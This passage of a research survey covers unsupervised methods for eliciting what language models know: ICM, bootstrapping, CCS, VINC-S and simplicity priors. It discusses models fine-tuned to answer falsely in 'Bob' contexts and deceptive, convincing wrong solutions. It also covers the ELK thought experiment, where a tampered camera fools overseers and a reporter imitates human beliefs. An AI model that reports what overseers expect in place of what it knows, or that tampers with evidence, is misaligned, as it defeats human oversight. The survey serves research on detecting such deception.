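2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with a labelled one are more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable given the current labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
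5. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At first, the search keeps 37% of changes that lower the score by 10 points. After 1,000 steps, it keeps only about 0.04% of them. This technique, based on simulated annealing, lets the search move away from a bad start.

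A new label adds its own negative term to the sum, so it raises the score only if it makes the other labels easier to predict. Examples that the model can label confidently subtract the least from the score, so the search tends to add them first. In a test with 128 examples, the search took between two and four steps per example on average.

### Repairing a contradiction

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

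- a: lying is more harmless than honesty
- b: honesty is more harmless than lying
- c: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- d: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

Claims a and b must have opposite labels, and so must c and d. Suppose the random start labels a as true, which is wrong, and labels c as false and d as true. The search now picks b. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them with α = 50.

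| a | b | c | d | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | none yet | false | true | 0.2, –, 0.7, 0.7 | −116 |
| true | true | false | true | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | −165 |
| true | false | false | true | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −139 |
| false | true | false | true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −21 |

Given the labels of c and d, the model favours "True" for b, which contradicts the label of a. Without a repair, the score would fall by 49 points, and even at the starting temperature the search would reject this correct label more than 99% of the time. The repair step compares the two consistent combinations in the last two rows and chooses the last one. The score rises by 95 points, so the search keeps that label for b and corrects the label of a.

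If all four labels were reversed, they would still satisfy both rules and predict one another. But the model assigns the original labels a higher probability, because it has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean. Unlike CCS, ICM therefore has a way to choose which group of statements to call true.

### Accuracy on three benchmarks

The model can be fine-tuned on the labels that ICM finds. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The model is Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks. Gold labels are a benchmark's own correct labels.

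| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Crowdsourced human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Without any examples or training, the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. ICM also did far better than CCS on all three tasks. For Alpaca, each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The training labels therefore contained more individual error, so the Alpaca result does not show that the model judges replies better than people do.

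ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. The model's mistakes therefore seem to follow a pattern that makes them less harmful than random ones.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) explains that the TruthfulQA figure is too favourable to ICM. The consistency check for this dataset uses the correct labels. It requires two answers to a question to get the same label if their correct labels are the same, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host the national government, and its answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that knows London is a capital can therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it.

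Without the logical part, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* concludes that mutual predictability matters most and that the logical part mainly prevents this collapse. Starting from eight wrong labels instead of random ones also caused only a moderate drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, since the search can revise early labels.

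A larger version of the method replaces long prompts with fine-tuning. It divides the data into parts and relabels each part with a model trained on the rest. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a counterpart trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

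### Poems about the sun

The same paper includes a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM's accuracy was no better than chance. Wen and colleagues give this as a general limitation: the method cannot elicit a concept that is not salient to the model. (Salience has a looser meaning here than the share of variation in the activations. It means how readily the model applies a concept to the task.)

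The sun labels might still score well despite this failure. After a hundred pairs labelled by this rule, a model might well infer the rule and predict the next label. But eight random labels don't reveal the rule, so the model defaults to its usual criteria for a good poem, and each new label reinforces them. Comparing the sun labelling's score with that of the labelling the search found would show whether the sun labelling scores lower or the search just never reaches it. The search could fail to find the true labels in the same way on a task where the model more readily applies some other concept.

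### Simpler techniques that do nearly as well

ICM combines several ingredients, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested which of them matter. They built simpler methods that never calculate mutual predictability.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many examples with gold labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of gold examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, but the examples show the model what kind of task it is doing. The labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with gold ones.

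In the second technique, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, and these labelled examples then go into the prompt when it labels others. Shrivastava and colleagues combined bootstrapping with logical consistency by correcting contradictory labels after each round. The combination recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning. Using only the most confident predictions as examples added little.

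The researchers also tested consistency alone. They took the predictions the model made without examples in the prompt, made them consistent and fine-tuned on the result. This almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

A small example suggests that the logical consistency rule can improve accuracy as well as prevent collapse. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.8 and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.7. Judged separately, both count as true, so one label in each such pair is wrong and accuracy is 50%. The consistency rule labels only the more probable claim true. This cancels the model's general tendency to answer "True" and reveals its small preference for A, much as normalisation in CCS removes the effect of the appended answer.

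In the discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, another person who replicated the project also found that consistency was the larger factor. The mentor of the follow-up work wrote there that they were more sceptical that mutual predictability is "load-bearing".

This is stronger evidence against ICM's compute-intensive scoring than against the idea that labels should predict one another. Bootstrapping also chooses each label based on other labels, as in step 3 of the search, and Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this may indirectly raise mutual predictability. Bootstrapping mainly omits the test that accepts or rejects a change. The comparison is also slightly unfair to ICM, because its published results used a prompt with a stray space at the end, which may have lowered accuracy.

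Shrivastava and colleagues could not correct this by rerunning ICM, because they failed to reproduce its results with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop. Labelling 256 examples with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

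The simpler methods have limits too. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and most gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. With that much data, gold labels probably teach the model something new, and a method that only draws out existing knowledge cannot do that. The study did not test ICM at this size.

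### Stress tests with salient features

No other feature competes strongly with correctness on these benchmarks, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which one does. Most of their tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. Because ICM takes a lot of compute, they tested bootstrapped prompting instead, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. They also tested CCS, CRC-TPC and a probe trained with labels on an easier task, judging statements that one number is larger than another.

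Two other versions of the GSM8K test replaced the professor's answer with a change to the style of one of the two solutions. One version added punctuation, such as exclamation marks, and the other used the past or future tense. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy with the professor's answer, and Cluster-Norm did not recover the loss. Most stayed within five points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems with the added punctuation, and within two with the tense changes.

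Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer does more damage because it is more salient. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately from the damage, and a professor's answer, unlike tense, is also evidence about the solution.

Two other datasets contain naturally occurring rival features. One, LIAR, consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly followed political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles described below still agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy. Even the probe trained on number comparisons did so.

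The result was similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

The LIAR result has two possible causes. An 8B model may represent political leaning more strongly than whether a politician's statistic is right, or it may not represent the statistic's accuracy at all. In the second case, no method could recover the right answer from the model, but a method that followed political leaning would still have failed.

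Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many probes, in the hope that some would track truth. These probes used either random directions or the directions along which the contrast pairs differ most. One weighting method reversed probes that disagreed with the majority so far, and another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. The second remedy trained a single probe on the easy labels as well as the CCS loss.

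On LIAR, ensembles of the high-variance directions tracked factual accuracy better than political leaning, but they did not help on Civil Comments. Adding easy labels also helped sometimes, but neither remedy was reliable.

The study tested no consistency rules beyond those already used in CCS and bootstrapping, so rules for compound statements might do better on LIAR.

### Which false labellings predict one another

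A group's opinions can strongly predict one another. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM on survey questions with a prompt that named a country or political affiliation. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B the resulting labels as examples and tested how well it predicted the group's answers to new questions. Its accuracy was 81.9% on American political surveys and 71.7% on international ones, compared with 81.0% and 71.2% when the examples showed the group's real majority answers. With labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, its accuracy was about eight points lower. The method did not significantly improve accuracy for political independents, whose views vary more and are harder to infer from one another.

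In these experiments, the prompt specified whose opinions to look for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues instead mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, and asked only whether each claim was correct. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. It treated one group's opinions, which fit together well, as facts.

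*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain how such a set of opinions could score higher than the true labels. It measures coherence by the probability of all the labels together, calculated by predicting each label from the ones before it. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is the number of bits needed to describe the labelling, so the most coherent labelling has the shortest description.

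Take a doctrine that the model considers unlikely at first, with a probability of 1%. That costs about 7 bits, but only once. If the doctrine has a definite position on each of 1,000 questions and the model predicts every position with a probability of 0.99, the labels cost another 14 or 15 bits, for a total of about 21. Now suppose the model is less sure of the truth and predicts each correct label with a probability of 0.9. The correct labelling then costs about 152 bits. The false doctrine wins easily, even though the model initially thought it unlikely. (The truth would win if the model predicted each correct label with a probability of 0.999, at a cost of about 1.4 bits.)

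ICM's own score favours the doctrine even more. It predicts each label from all the others, both earlier and later, so the other 999 labels have already revealed the doctrine when any label is scored, and the initial 7 bits disappear.

Qiu and colleagues address the objection that coherence might lead to conspiracy theories. They answer that a pretrained model was trained on a lot of accurate text, so most false systems will contradict what it has learned and score worse. They leave open whether this is enough to identify a single best labelling. In the example above, the model's knowledge favours the correct labels only if it makes them predictable, which is least likely on hard questions.

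This answer is also weak against errors that most people share, because the training text contains them too. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. TruthfulQA is a poor test of this because people have already identified the misconceptions it contains and written about them. In the discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone who ran the method on TruthfulQA asked the system to explain its labels. It described one group as factually correct or carefully qualified and the other as myths and misconceptions. A model could separate these groups by recognising the style of an urban legend, which an error that nearly everyone still believes would not have.

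ICM can recover widely shared opinions on moral questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to crowdsourced moral judgements and found at least 81% agreement with the crowd in all four models tested. Because these judgements record what contributors thought, whether or not they were right, the result doesn't show whether ICM's labels would match the crowd's opinion or the truth when the two differ.

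Errors made up separately for each question are less of a threat. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write two kinds of solutions to advanced maths problems, some honest and some meant to be wrong but convincing. A very small model that judged the solutions one at a time gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But when they measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. However, GPT-5 wrote these errors on request, and a deceiver who made the same error throughout might produce solutions that predict one another just as well.

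Random words such as "Banana" and "Shed" lie between these cases. The model can predict labels that follow the word only if it picks up the pattern from the examples in the prompt. The search is unlikely to start with that pattern, because eight random labels have only a 1 in 128 chance of matching it perfectly in either direction. On a task like Alpaca, labelling by the word alone would also break the logical rule, so the model would have to pick up the combination of word and claim, as CCS did in the activations. The sun poems and the small effect of punctuation suggest that this would rarely happen, but none of these studies tested ICM with planted random words.

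## Requiring the same verdict for every wording

Rewording a statement without changing its meaning does not change whether it is true. A probe that detects what the model knows should therefore give every wording of a statement the same verdict, while a probe that detects features of the phrasing may not. This requirement, called paraphrase invariance, matters because prompt wording strongly affects unsupervised probes.

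### Three prompts for the same questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested their probes on TruthfulQA with three prompts. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The literal prompt first told the model to read each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The professor prompt presented the same text as instructions to a Professor Smith. They copied this text from the original TruthfulQA paper so that they would be testing a prompt people might ordinarily use.

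On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave higher accuracy than the default, especially with CRC-TPC and k-means. On T5-FLAN-XXL the differences were less systematic, and on T5-11B most probes did no better than chance with any prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. That claim is a little too strong for TruthfulQA, because telling a model how to read an ambiguous question can change which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and when they repeated the experiment on that dataset, the accuracies varied too much to support a conclusion.

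The main test therefore used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. The table shows the accuracies for Mistral-7B, including those of its direct answers.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC with Cluster-Norm | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |
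| Probe with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Direct answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself, because it makes the model simulate a different quality of knowledge. But the prompt probably changes how salient truth is compared with other features, which is a simpler explanation and fits their figures better. A linear probe trained with labels was equally accurate with all three prompts, and the model's direct answers did not improve with the longer prompts. The literal prompt also helped CRC-TPC as much as the professor prompt did, although it mentions no character. If so, a distractor interferes when the default prompt is used, and Cluster-Norm may have failed to remove that distractor because it did not split the claims into clusters.

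Someone without labels can't tell which prompt to use, and training on several prompts at once does not solve this. Burns and colleagues used several prompt templates per dataset in the original CCS experiments, and Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference between using one and several. The CCS loss only compares the two halves of a contrast pair, never two wordings of the same question.

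*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) uses a loss to train a language model, without labels, to make the same prediction for an input whichever prompt is used. A probe can be trained to meet the same requirement without changing the model.

### How VINC-S works

In spring 2023, a team from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI and other institutions developed such a probe as a follow-up to CCS, called VINC-S for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. They compared paraphrases to the altered images that researchers use to train image classifiers. A cropped photograph of a dog looks different from the original but still shows a dog.

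VINC-S starts with a set of statements, each in several wordings, and makes a contrast pair from every wording. It looks for a direction w in the activations and gives each text a score, which is its position along w. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two halves of a pair, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be their averages over all wordings of a statement. The method adds up four quantities:

variance = Var(c⁺) + Var(c⁻)

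invariance = −[average variance of s⁺ between wordings + average variance of s⁻ between wordings]

negative covariance = −2 Cov(c⁺, c⁻)

supervision = variance between the mean activations of true and of false statements, along w

The variance term is large when different statements get very different scores. It serves the same purpose as the confidence term in CCS. The invariance term is zero if all wordings of a statement get the same score, and it becomes more negative the more the scores differ. The negative covariance term corresponds to negation consistency. With equal weights, the variance and negative covariance terms add up to Var(c⁺ − c⁻), which is what CRC-TPC maximises.

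The supervision term is optional and needs labels for some trusted statements. Used alone, it gives the difference-in-means probe, whose direction runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones.

Each term can be written as wᵀMw, where M is a matrix calculated from the activations. The weighted sum therefore has the same form:

wᵀAw, with A = αA_variance + βA_invariance + γA_covariance + σA_supervision

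The weights α, β, γ and σ are zero or positive and set the importance of each term. Since a longer w would inflate the sum, the method only considers vectors of length one. The standard way to find a maximum under such a condition is to set the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero, which gives

Aw = λw

The vectors that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of A, and each one's λ is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length one, wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue.

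This solution is exact and, unlike the CCS solution, does not depend on random starting weights. But w and −w give the same sum, so VINC-S still does not determine which end of the direction means "true". EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose.

They also took two steps that are not part of the formula. Before fitting the probe, they erased linear information about which answer a text ended in and which template it used. When applying the probe, they took the difference between the two halves of each pair and averaged it over all wordings. They report that this averaging has a large effect on performance.

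### A distractor that changes with the wording

A simplified version of the method shows what the invariance term can remove. It scores each feature using the difference between the feature's values on the two halves of a pair. The score is the variance of this difference between statements, after averaging over wordings, minus its variance between wordings of the same statement.

Suppose each statement comes in four wordings. Truth has a variance of 1 across statements, and the model's estimate of it shifts with the wording, with a variance of 0.1. The texts also contain a random word, as in the Banana and Shed experiment, and the model encodes the combination of this word and the appended answer more strongly than truth, with a variance of 2.

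| Feature | Variance between statements | Variance between wordings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random word, drawn anew for each wording | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Random word, the same in all four wordings | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

When the researcher draws a new word for each wording, averaging four independent draws divides the variance by four, which leaves 0.5 between statements. The other 1.5 is variance between wordings, which the method subtracts, so the word's eigenvalue is −1.0. Truth's eigenvalue is 0.9, and the method chooses truth because it picks the highest value, not the largest in size. If each question keeps its word in every wording, there is no variance between wordings to subtract, and the word's eigenvalue is more than twice truth's.

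In the first case, the averaging alone would have been enough, since 0.5 is already less than 1. The penalty matters more when the distractor is stronger. With k wordings and a distractor of variance v, averaging leaves v/k, which exceeds truth's variance of 1 once v is larger than k. With the penalty, the distractor's score is

v/k − v(k − 1)/k = v(2 − k)/k

This is negative for three or more wordings, however large v is. With two wordings it is exactly zero.

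The original Banana and Shed experiment is closer to the second case, because each review has only one of the two words. Templates that only change the text around the review and its word would leave the distractor in place. Rewriting the whole text might remove the word, but it would not remove a distractor that belongs to the content. For example, CCS found the pleasantness of a continuation in COPA, and a continuation in which guests go hungry is unpleasant however it is worded.

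### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on a benchmark built to show whether a probe still recovers the truth when the model's answer is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark, which was made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each fine-tuned model answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, one trained on film or product reviews calls a review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words, and one trained on capitals takes a region's most populous city to be its capital.

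The benchmark also ranks questions by difficulty, counting the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number for addition, and on how small the city is for facts about cities. In the main test, a probe trains on Alice's easy questions and must classify Bob's hard ones correctly. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers, and the model is truthful on those but perhaps not on the rest.

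Mallen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovered. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, 0.53 on average. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best method, a probe trained with labels that reads both halves of each contrast pair, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75% of the gap. CCS and CRC-TPC each recovered 54%.

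These probes were trained only on Alice's contexts, yet they mostly matched the truth rather than Bob's answers, so the truth must still be readable while the model is producing a wrong answer. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, those trained with labels sometimes matched the model's output instead. CCS and CRC-TPC rarely did, and they tended to work in Bob's contexts if they had worked in Alice's.

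However, CCS and CRC-TPC did worse when they were trained on all the data, including Bob's contexts and hard questions. An unsupervised method can in principle use these because it needs no labels for them, but CCS then recovered only 15% of the gap and CRC-TPC 36%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised, and that their advantage is a tendency to find features that don't depend on context.

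A further experiment shows how much the wording matters. Normally, all questions in a dataset use the same template. In a second version on Mistral-7B, each question got a random one of at least ten templates that varied in style and syntax. A third version also varied the text but put each statement in a fixed frame ending with "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions, which is negative when the probe did worse than the floor.

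| Method | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed text in a fixed frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels, on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CRC-TPC | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| CRC-TPC trained on all data | 35% | −5% | 67% |

Mixing templates barely affected the probe trained with labels but ruined the unsupervised ones. The activations still encoded the truth, but differences between templates were probably more salient. Each question appeared in only one template, like the random word that stays with its question, and a method given one wording per question can't measure whether its verdict depends on the template. The fixed frame mostly solved the problem without any new loss term. It may have helped because the probe reads the activations right after the question about correctness, where the texts are most alike.

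### What the invariance term added

EleutherAI tried many combinations of the four weights on the same transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, with the fixed frame, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.63 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

These figures are lower than those of Mallen and colleagues partly because they include layers where probes work badly.

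The best settings all used the variance term and left out negative covariance. Averaged over all layers, the negative covariance term was harmful, though adding variance partly made up for it. EleutherAI had suspected that the variance term was useless because no principle links it to truth. Similarly, Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term in the CCS loss was more useful than the consistency term. Paraphrase invariance, the new term, "might be slightly useful". All the effects were small. In the layer that Mallen and colleagues' rule selects, almost any weighting that included variance worked well.

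One likely reason for the small effects is that the evaluation already enforces some of the consistency that the terms train for. Subtracting the two halves of a pair gives a verdict that exactly reverses when the halves are swapped, and averaging over wordings gives one verdict for all of them. EleutherAI did both for every probe, including those trained without the corresponding terms. They had also erased the template from the activations, so the invariance term could only act on combinations of template and content.

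Paraphrase invariance also has little chance to help in this test. In Alice's contexts, the truth, Alice's opinion and the model's output agree in every wording, so a probe for any of the three satisfies the invariance term. The three differ only in Bob's contexts, which the training data do not include. A dataset with strong distractors in its phrasing would be a better test of invariance. Another weakness, which EleutherAI mention, is that the probe reads the activations at the answer that the contrast pairs add to the prompt, and the fine-tuned models had not been trained to produce anything at that position.

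They judge the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because no method generalised predictably better than the others. They also report that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, found paraphrase invariance unhelpful in that setting. They still recommend trying it again. The argument for the constraint assumes that a model gives a statement roughly the same credence however it is phrased, and they expect this to be truer of more capable models.

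### Does truth itself survive rewording?

If the model's estimate of truth changes with the wording, the invariance term also penalises truth. This penalty was only 0.1 in the worked example. If it were 0.5, truth would score 0.5, and a feature that never changed with the wording would score higher with a variance of only 0.7.

Several recent studies suggest that such losses are realistic. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes, with labels, on the altered texts. These probes were less accurate than those trained on the original statements, so the truth had not simply moved to another direction. Accuracy fell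 further when the model assigned the altered text a lower probability. Translation hardly lowered the probability, but it reduced accuracy more than this pattern predicts.

Haller and colleagues' results do not clearly support EleutherAI's hope for stronger models. Among the models they compared, accuracy fell fastest with the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and slowest with the small Gemma-3 4B. But when they asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust, so larger models may still handle rewording better in some way that the probes do not detect. Haller and colleagues also note that their changes are less natural than a good paraphrase, which is hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. A probe that fails on typos might still work when "Paris is in France" is changed to "France is where Paris is".

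*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests a fixed probe on reworded questions. The probe's honesty direction was almost perfect on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but on paraphrases it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model architectures. Swapping individual words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If the direction's dependence on exact phrasing were the only cause, swapping words should have lowered it less, so something else may also have contributed, such as the use of questions held out from training.

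VINC-S needs a single direction that works for every wording, because it applies the same w to all of them. Poulis and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that some wordings can share one. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on the same statements after an instruction like "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions with and without an instruction were almost at right angles, but the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Instructions also helped probes generalise between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations generalised only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. Their largest model had nine billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

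This, together with the fixed frame in the Quirky Models benchmark, suggests that all the wordings should ask the model to judge whether something is correct and vary only in how they ask and how they phrase the statement. Comparing a bare statement with an explicit question changes what the model is doing as well as the wording, so truth may fail the test along with the distractors.

### What stays the same in every wording

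If a dataset has 1,000 questions in four wordings each, negation consistency allows 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the 4,000 contrast pairs. Requiring the same label for every wording of a question leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰, one for each way to label the questions. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem therefore still applies to any rule that depends only on what a question means. A rule about whether the question concerns animals meets this requirement, but the rule about the letter "k" does not, since a paraphrase can add or remove the letter.

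Requiring the same verdict for every wording can exclude features of style, length, punctuation and word choice, if the paraphrases vary them. Researchers do not have to identify these features beforehand, which is an advantage over deleting distractors by hand. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it also keeps the topic, the political leaning of a claim and any remark in the prompt that the researcher leaves unchanged. If a professor's wrong answer accompanies every wording of a maths problem, a probe that tracks the professor's answer gives the same verdict each time and so satisfies the constraint.

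Invariance also does not determine which verdict to keep when the prompts disagree. CRC-TPC classified 66% of the claims in CommonClaim correctly with one prompt and 79% with another. A probe could satisfy the constraint by giving the less accurate verdicts with both prompts.

Features that track a persona's beliefs are especially likely to pass this test, because someone who believes a myth believes it in any wording. The same is true of the average person, whose opinion a model might track. The data can also imply a persona that no prompt mentions, for example if all the questions read like a quiz about folk remedies.

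A researcher could vary the character as well as the wording, putting Alice in one version of a question, a professor in another and nobody in a third. The correct answer would stay the same while the characters' opinions differed, so the invariance term would penalize a probe that tracked the opinion of whichever character was present. It would not penalize a probe that tracked what most people believe, or one that tracked a particular person's beliefs if the model computes those in every context.

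## Preferring the simplest feature

Many features satisfy consistency rules and paraphrase invariance equally well, so choosing between them requires another criterion. One proposal is to take the simplest feature. "True" is shorter to state than "true, except that anything about companies is reversed", so a search that preferred short rules would seem to favour truth. Whether it does depends on how the search measures simplicity. People call a feature simple if its probe has a short description, if the probe takes little compute, or if the model itself uses the feature.

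### How simplicity enters a search

A preference for short descriptions takes the form of a penalty added to the loss:

total loss = CCS loss + λ · (length of the probe's description)

The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to a probe's shortness relative to the other criteria. No general method can calculate the length of a probe's shortest description, so researchers use substitutes. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, and early stopping ends training before the probe has adapted to every detail of the data. Researchers can also favour probes that need less computation by penalising the number of steps from the activations to the probe's answer.

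Restricting the search to features the model uses removes candidates instead of scoring them. Hänni, who suggested this restriction for CCS, concedes that nobody has a method for listing a model's features. The search therefore has to cover a continuous space, such as all directions in the activations, which almost always contains directions that are not features. A researcher can test a single direction by deleting it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change.

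The linear probe in CCS is already short to describe and quick to compute, with one weight and one multiplication per activation. How many labellings this simplicity rules out depends on the number of questions. CCS answers "Yes" when the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text, so its answer depends on which side of a plane through the origin the difference between the two texts' activations falls. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and the differences have no special alignment. By a standard result in geometry, such planes can label 4,096 questions in every possible way, and 8,192 questions in exactly half of the possible ways. With 16,384 questions, they can produce fewer than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings, but the number of labellings left still has about 4,000 digits.

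Simplicity penalties help prevent overfitting. When Roger (2023) removed the weight decay from CCS in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. Roger recommends more data or stronger penalties than the original experiments used. But a distractor such as "Shed" also generalizes to new questions, so preventing overfitting does not exclude it.

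### The direct translator and the human simulator

The hope that simplicity might favour honest reports comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A second component, the reporter, reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes where they are sure of the answer.

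Two very different reporters can answer every training question correctly. The direct translator translates whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's location into human terms. The human simulator infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe. Their answers differ only in scenes that would fool a person. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistake.

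Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favour the translator. They assume error-free labels, so training selects the reporter with the lower penalty. They also assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

Penalising complexity can favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a description of everything the person believes and how they reason, while the translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's network. If, to use invented figures, the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the translator takes 1 million, the penalty selects the translator. With a larger predictor, the penalty could select the simulator instead. If that predictor represents the world as atoms or fields instead of solid objects, translating "diamond"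 into its terms might take 50 million bits, while the simulator still takes 10 million because the person has not changed. Training a separate reporter for a single question makes the translator shorter, but its length still has no obvious upper limit.

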